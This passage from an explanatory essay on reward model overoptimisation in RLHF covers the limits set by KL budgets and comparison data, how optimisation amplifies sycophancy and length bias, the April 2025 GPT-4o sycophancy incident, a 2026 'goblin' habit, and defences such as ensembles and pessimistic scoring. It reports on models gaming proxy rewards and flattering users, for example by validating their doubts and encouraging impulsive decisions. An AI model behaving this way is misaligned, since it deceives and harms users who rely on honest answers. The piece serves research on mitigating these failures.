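Gao and colleagues didn't find an equally clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026 from a deliberately simple model. Every possible answer has an independent reward, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability *p*. A developer has *M* comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of at most *K*. However the developer uses the data, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

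$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The lower of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit, and each comes from its own half of the proof.

The first half concerns the KL budget. The starting policy picks answers without knowing their rewards, so the reward *R* of its answer is a random draw around the mean μ. A new policy can do better only by making high-reward answers more likely, which costs KL divergence. By a standard inequality, for any positive number *t*,

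$$t\,\Delta \le K + \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{t(R-\mu)}\right] \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

where the average is over the starting policy's answers. Dividing by *t* and choosing *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, which gives the tightest limit, shows that the gain is at most σ√(2*K*). Doubling the gain therefore takes at least four times the KL divergence, even with perfect knowledge of every reward.

The second half concerns the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The most anyone could do is find the best of the 2*pM* answers. The best of *m* draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean. This gives the second limit, apart from the extra 1, which allows for choosing an answer outside the data.

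Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this bound. If the comparisons cover every pair among about √(2*M*) answers, picking the highest-ranked suitable one gives at least 1/√2 of the maximum gain when *K* and *M* are large. This also holds when the choices contain Bradley–Terry noise. The gain therefore grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*). A KL budget much smaller than log *M* wastes information in the data, and a much larger one risks overoptimisation.

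They tested the dependence on *M* with a gold reward model of 70 billion weights. The starting policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 separate pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score it reached for any *n*. They also tried reweighting the answers as an ideal KL-penalised policy would.

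With error-free labels, a curve of the form *a* + *b*√(log *M*) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, it explained 99%, compared with 80% for a curve in √*M* and 57% for a straight line in *M*. When the gold model's choices included Bradley–Terry noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, the *a* + *b*√(log *M*) curve explained about 95 or 96%.

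The experiment supports very slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. A curve in log *M* without the square root fitted the smallest proxy about as well, though the square root did better for the larger ones. Each curve had two adjustable constants and only ten points to fit, so the fit tests the shape of the growth, not the size of the gain the theory predicts. Aouad and colleagues also did not use human labels or train a policy by reinforcement learning.

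Where data is the limit, the rule implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, raises the idealised gain by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 600}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.6}{6.4}} \approx 1.4$$

or about 40%. This assumes that nearly all the compared answers are relevant to every prompt. If only 1% are, the same increase in data raises the upper bound by about 84%, because the smaller dataset has so few relevant answers to begin with.

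### How hard to push a model built from fifty comparisons

Taken literally, the rule would let a developer with 50 comparisons use a KL budget of about log 50, or 3.9, which corresponds to picking the best of about 130 options. If only a tenth of the comparisons were relevant to the decision, the budget would fall to 1.6, which corresponds to picking the best of about 12. With 300,000 relevant comparisons, the developer could pick the best of about 800,000.

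These figures are rough guides, not safe limits, because the theory treats every option as unrelated to the others. A small-data preference model uses features, so a comparison between two grant applications also helps to score the other 998. If the features and the formula are right, the model can support more selection than the rule suggests.

If a learned score is wrong somewhere, a wide search will find the error. The linear model in the mini-golf study always chose a shot near the edge of the robot's range, and the same would happen if someone used a linear model to design the ideal grant application. The search would make every favourable feature as large as possible, far beyond anything the person had judged, and would ignore any cost that the features left out.

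Ranking existing options is therefore much safer than designing new ones with the same model. Someone who wants to search for new designs should keep each feature, and preferably each combination of features, within the range that the person has compared. The person can also look at the top few options before anyone acts on the ranking. This takes a few minutes and catches obvious mistakes among the top options, where selection concentrates them. An RLHF developer can't review the millions of answers a policy generates in training this way.

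### How a mild taste for flattery grows

Policies often exploit biases towards long or flattering responses because these are easy to produce for almost any prompt. Even if labellers favour them only slightly, optimisation turns the small difference in score into a large change in behaviour.

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers flatter the user, and that these score 0.11 higher than otherwise equal answers. That gap corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons, as the more flattering side did in the HUMAINE votes after adjusting for model strength. The ideal KL-penalised policy multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by *e* to the power 0.11/β, where β is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The share of flattering answers rises to 43% when β is 0.1 and to about 98% when β is 0.02, although people's preference for flattery hasn't changed.

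*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a general condition for when optimisation increases *sycophancy*, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average. A policy that almost never agrees with the false belief before training changes little, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

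The researchers then tested public reward models on factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, because optimisation amplifies whichever kind of answer scores higher.

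The bias in the score comes from the comparisons, but counting how often agreement wins isn't enough to find it. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine correcting answers 60% of the time, and beats a tenth only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are slightly negative, so the fitted scores favour correction on average, even though agreement wins more than half the time against nine of the ten correcting answers.

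Labellers may reward agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when labellers judge answers to their own prompts, as in the conversations that Bai and colleagues collected.

Length bias is hard to remove. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but didn't stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Models that were smaller or had a smaller KL budget relied more on length. This fits the WorldPM results, in which a large model needed millions of pairs to learn the exceptions to "longer is better".

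### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of flattery in a deployed system followed a ChatGPT update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had recognised that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

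OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users rate single answers rather than comparing them, but their ratings are also a proxy for what helps them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

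The tests before release didn't catch the problem. Results on standard evaluations were good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. A trial that measures whether users like a model is weak evidence that training on a reward based on whether users like its answers has gone well, because the trial and the reward share much of the same bias. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

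### Goblins in 2026

A more recent case shows that a system can learn an odd preference that nobody wanted. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and kept rising in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions were therefore nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

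OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The company had wanted playful language, and creature metaphors happened to score well as playful. OpenAI doesn't say whether people's comparisons produced this reward, so the case is evidence about optimising scores in general, not about RLHF specifically.

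The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where the reward didn't apply. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which the policy mentioned goblins more often, some of its answers became examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit from them. Correcting a score doesn't undo what a policy has learned from it, and GPT-5.5 had already begun training when the company removed the reward and filtered the training data.

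### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty is the simplest defence, since it needs no estimate of where the proxy is wrong. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, though, it worked much like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They add that this result may depend on the training settings.

A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation can also prevent useful improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) optimised a small language model against proxies trained on data in which 25% of the labels were wrong. With a single proxy, they needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and this made the final policy notably worse. The penalty restrains every change to the policy equally, including changes that the data strongly supports.

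### Asking several models, or one cautious one

An ensemble can restrain the policy more selectively, by lowering the score of answers on which separately trained reward models disagree. Suppose five models score two answers to the same prompt:

| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Answer B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |

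B has the higher average because of a single high score. Using the lowest score instead, or subtracting a penalty for variance from the average, ranks A higher. The models' scores first need a common zero, because comparisons leave each model's zero arbitrary.

Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with ensembles of five, using a gold model with 7 billion weights. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, while the plain average still overoptimised when the labels were noisy. With a small proxy, ensembles beat the average single model's final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it. A single model needed a penalty 20 times as large.

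These are old results on small models. The five reward models shared the same training data and pretrained network, and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. If all five learn that longer answers are better, they will all give a long, empty answer a high score, and the penalty for disagreement will be small. Aouad and colleagues cite a later paper by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

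Ensembles of large models also take a lot of memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for estimating uncertainty from a single reward model for this reason. Asghari and colleagues reduced the memory and computation in another way, by attaching 100 small networks to one shared model.

With a single model, a developer can use a *pessimistic* estimate, which replaces the best guess of an option's score with the low end of its plausible range. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this for a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features φ:

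$$\text{pessimistic score} = \hat\theta\cdot(\phi - v) - c\,\sqrt{(\phi - v)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\phi - v)}$$

The first part is the usual score, with fitted weights θ, measured relative to a reference option with features *v*. The second is a margin for uncertainty, where *c* sets the degree of caution. The matrix Σ measures how much the compared pairs differed in each direction, so the margin is large for an option that differs from the reference in ways the compared pairs rarely did.

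Zhu and colleagues prove that there is a problem with only four options where choosing by the ordinary best fit loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic choice's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* comparisons. The ordinary best fit could fail this way if people compare three options thousands of times and the fourth only once. If the fourth wins by luck, the best fit may put it first, and more comparisons among the other three won't correct the mistake.

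The guarantee requires the data to cover the best option reasonably well. A pessimistic method can't identify a good option that nobody has tested, and will tend to avoid it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes limited coverage, and the mismatch between the data and the policy one wants to learn, as fundamental challenges of learning from any fixed dataset.

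Small-data preference models provide the uncertainty estimates that these cautious methods need. The Laplace approximation gives a range for every weight, and a Gaussian process gives one for every option's score. Suppose a model scores one grant application at 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and another at 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The first has the higher estimate, but subtracting one standard deviation from each leaves 0.5 and 1.3, which puts the second ahead. This adjustment takes almost no extra work, but a standard reward model gives only the scores, without the standard deviations.

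This uncertainty covers only what the model could learn from more comparisons. If the person cares about something that isn't among the features, the model can be confidently wrong, and no margin calculated from the fitted weights will show the error.

### New comparisons on the current policy's answers

Fresh comparisons address the cause more directly, because they show how people judge the answers the policy has started to write. If the policy has begun to write long, empty answers and labellers reject them, the updated reward model can learn to score them lower. Collecting fresh comparisons doesn't require an uncertainty estimate, though one can help to choose which answers to compare. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair whose features differ in the direction the data covers least. Uncertainty about an option is therefore a reason to ask about it during data collection, even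 though it counts against the option when someone has to act on the score.

Gao and colleagues calculated how much this might help. If a policy moves a total distance *d*, and the developer collects new comparisons and retrains the proxy for each of *k* equal stages, their reinforcement learning curve implies an extra gain of

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With α = 1, β = 0.3 and *d* = 10, the gain would be about 3.1 with one reward model and 7.3 with four in succession. These figures are calculated, not experimental, and assume that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the stages' distances add up to *d*. The formula must fail at some point, since the gain can't keep growing as the stages get shorter.

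New comparisons also can't correct an error that the labellers share. If people always prefer the flattering answer, each round of data will train the reward model to prefer it too. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for answers that agree with a false belief, by just enough to keep such agreement from becoming more common than it was before training. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they haven't tested whether the policy stays as useful in practice. The method also requires a program that can detect agreement, even when it is only implied. Such a program makes mistakes, and the policy may learn to flatter in ways it misses.
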